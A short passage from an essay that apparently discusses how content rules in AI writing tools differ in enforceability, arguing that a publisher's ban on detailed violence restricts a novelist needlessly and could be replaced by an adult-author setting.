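The two kinds of norm also differ in how they can be enforced. A government can make hosts and commercial services follow a rule that protects other people, but it can't easily enforce that rule on the novelist's laptop. She has the most freedom on that laptop and the least in the publisher's editing tool, where the rule against detailed violence isn't needed to protect anyone from her. The publisher could fix this without access to any model's weights by giving its adult authors a setting for violence.
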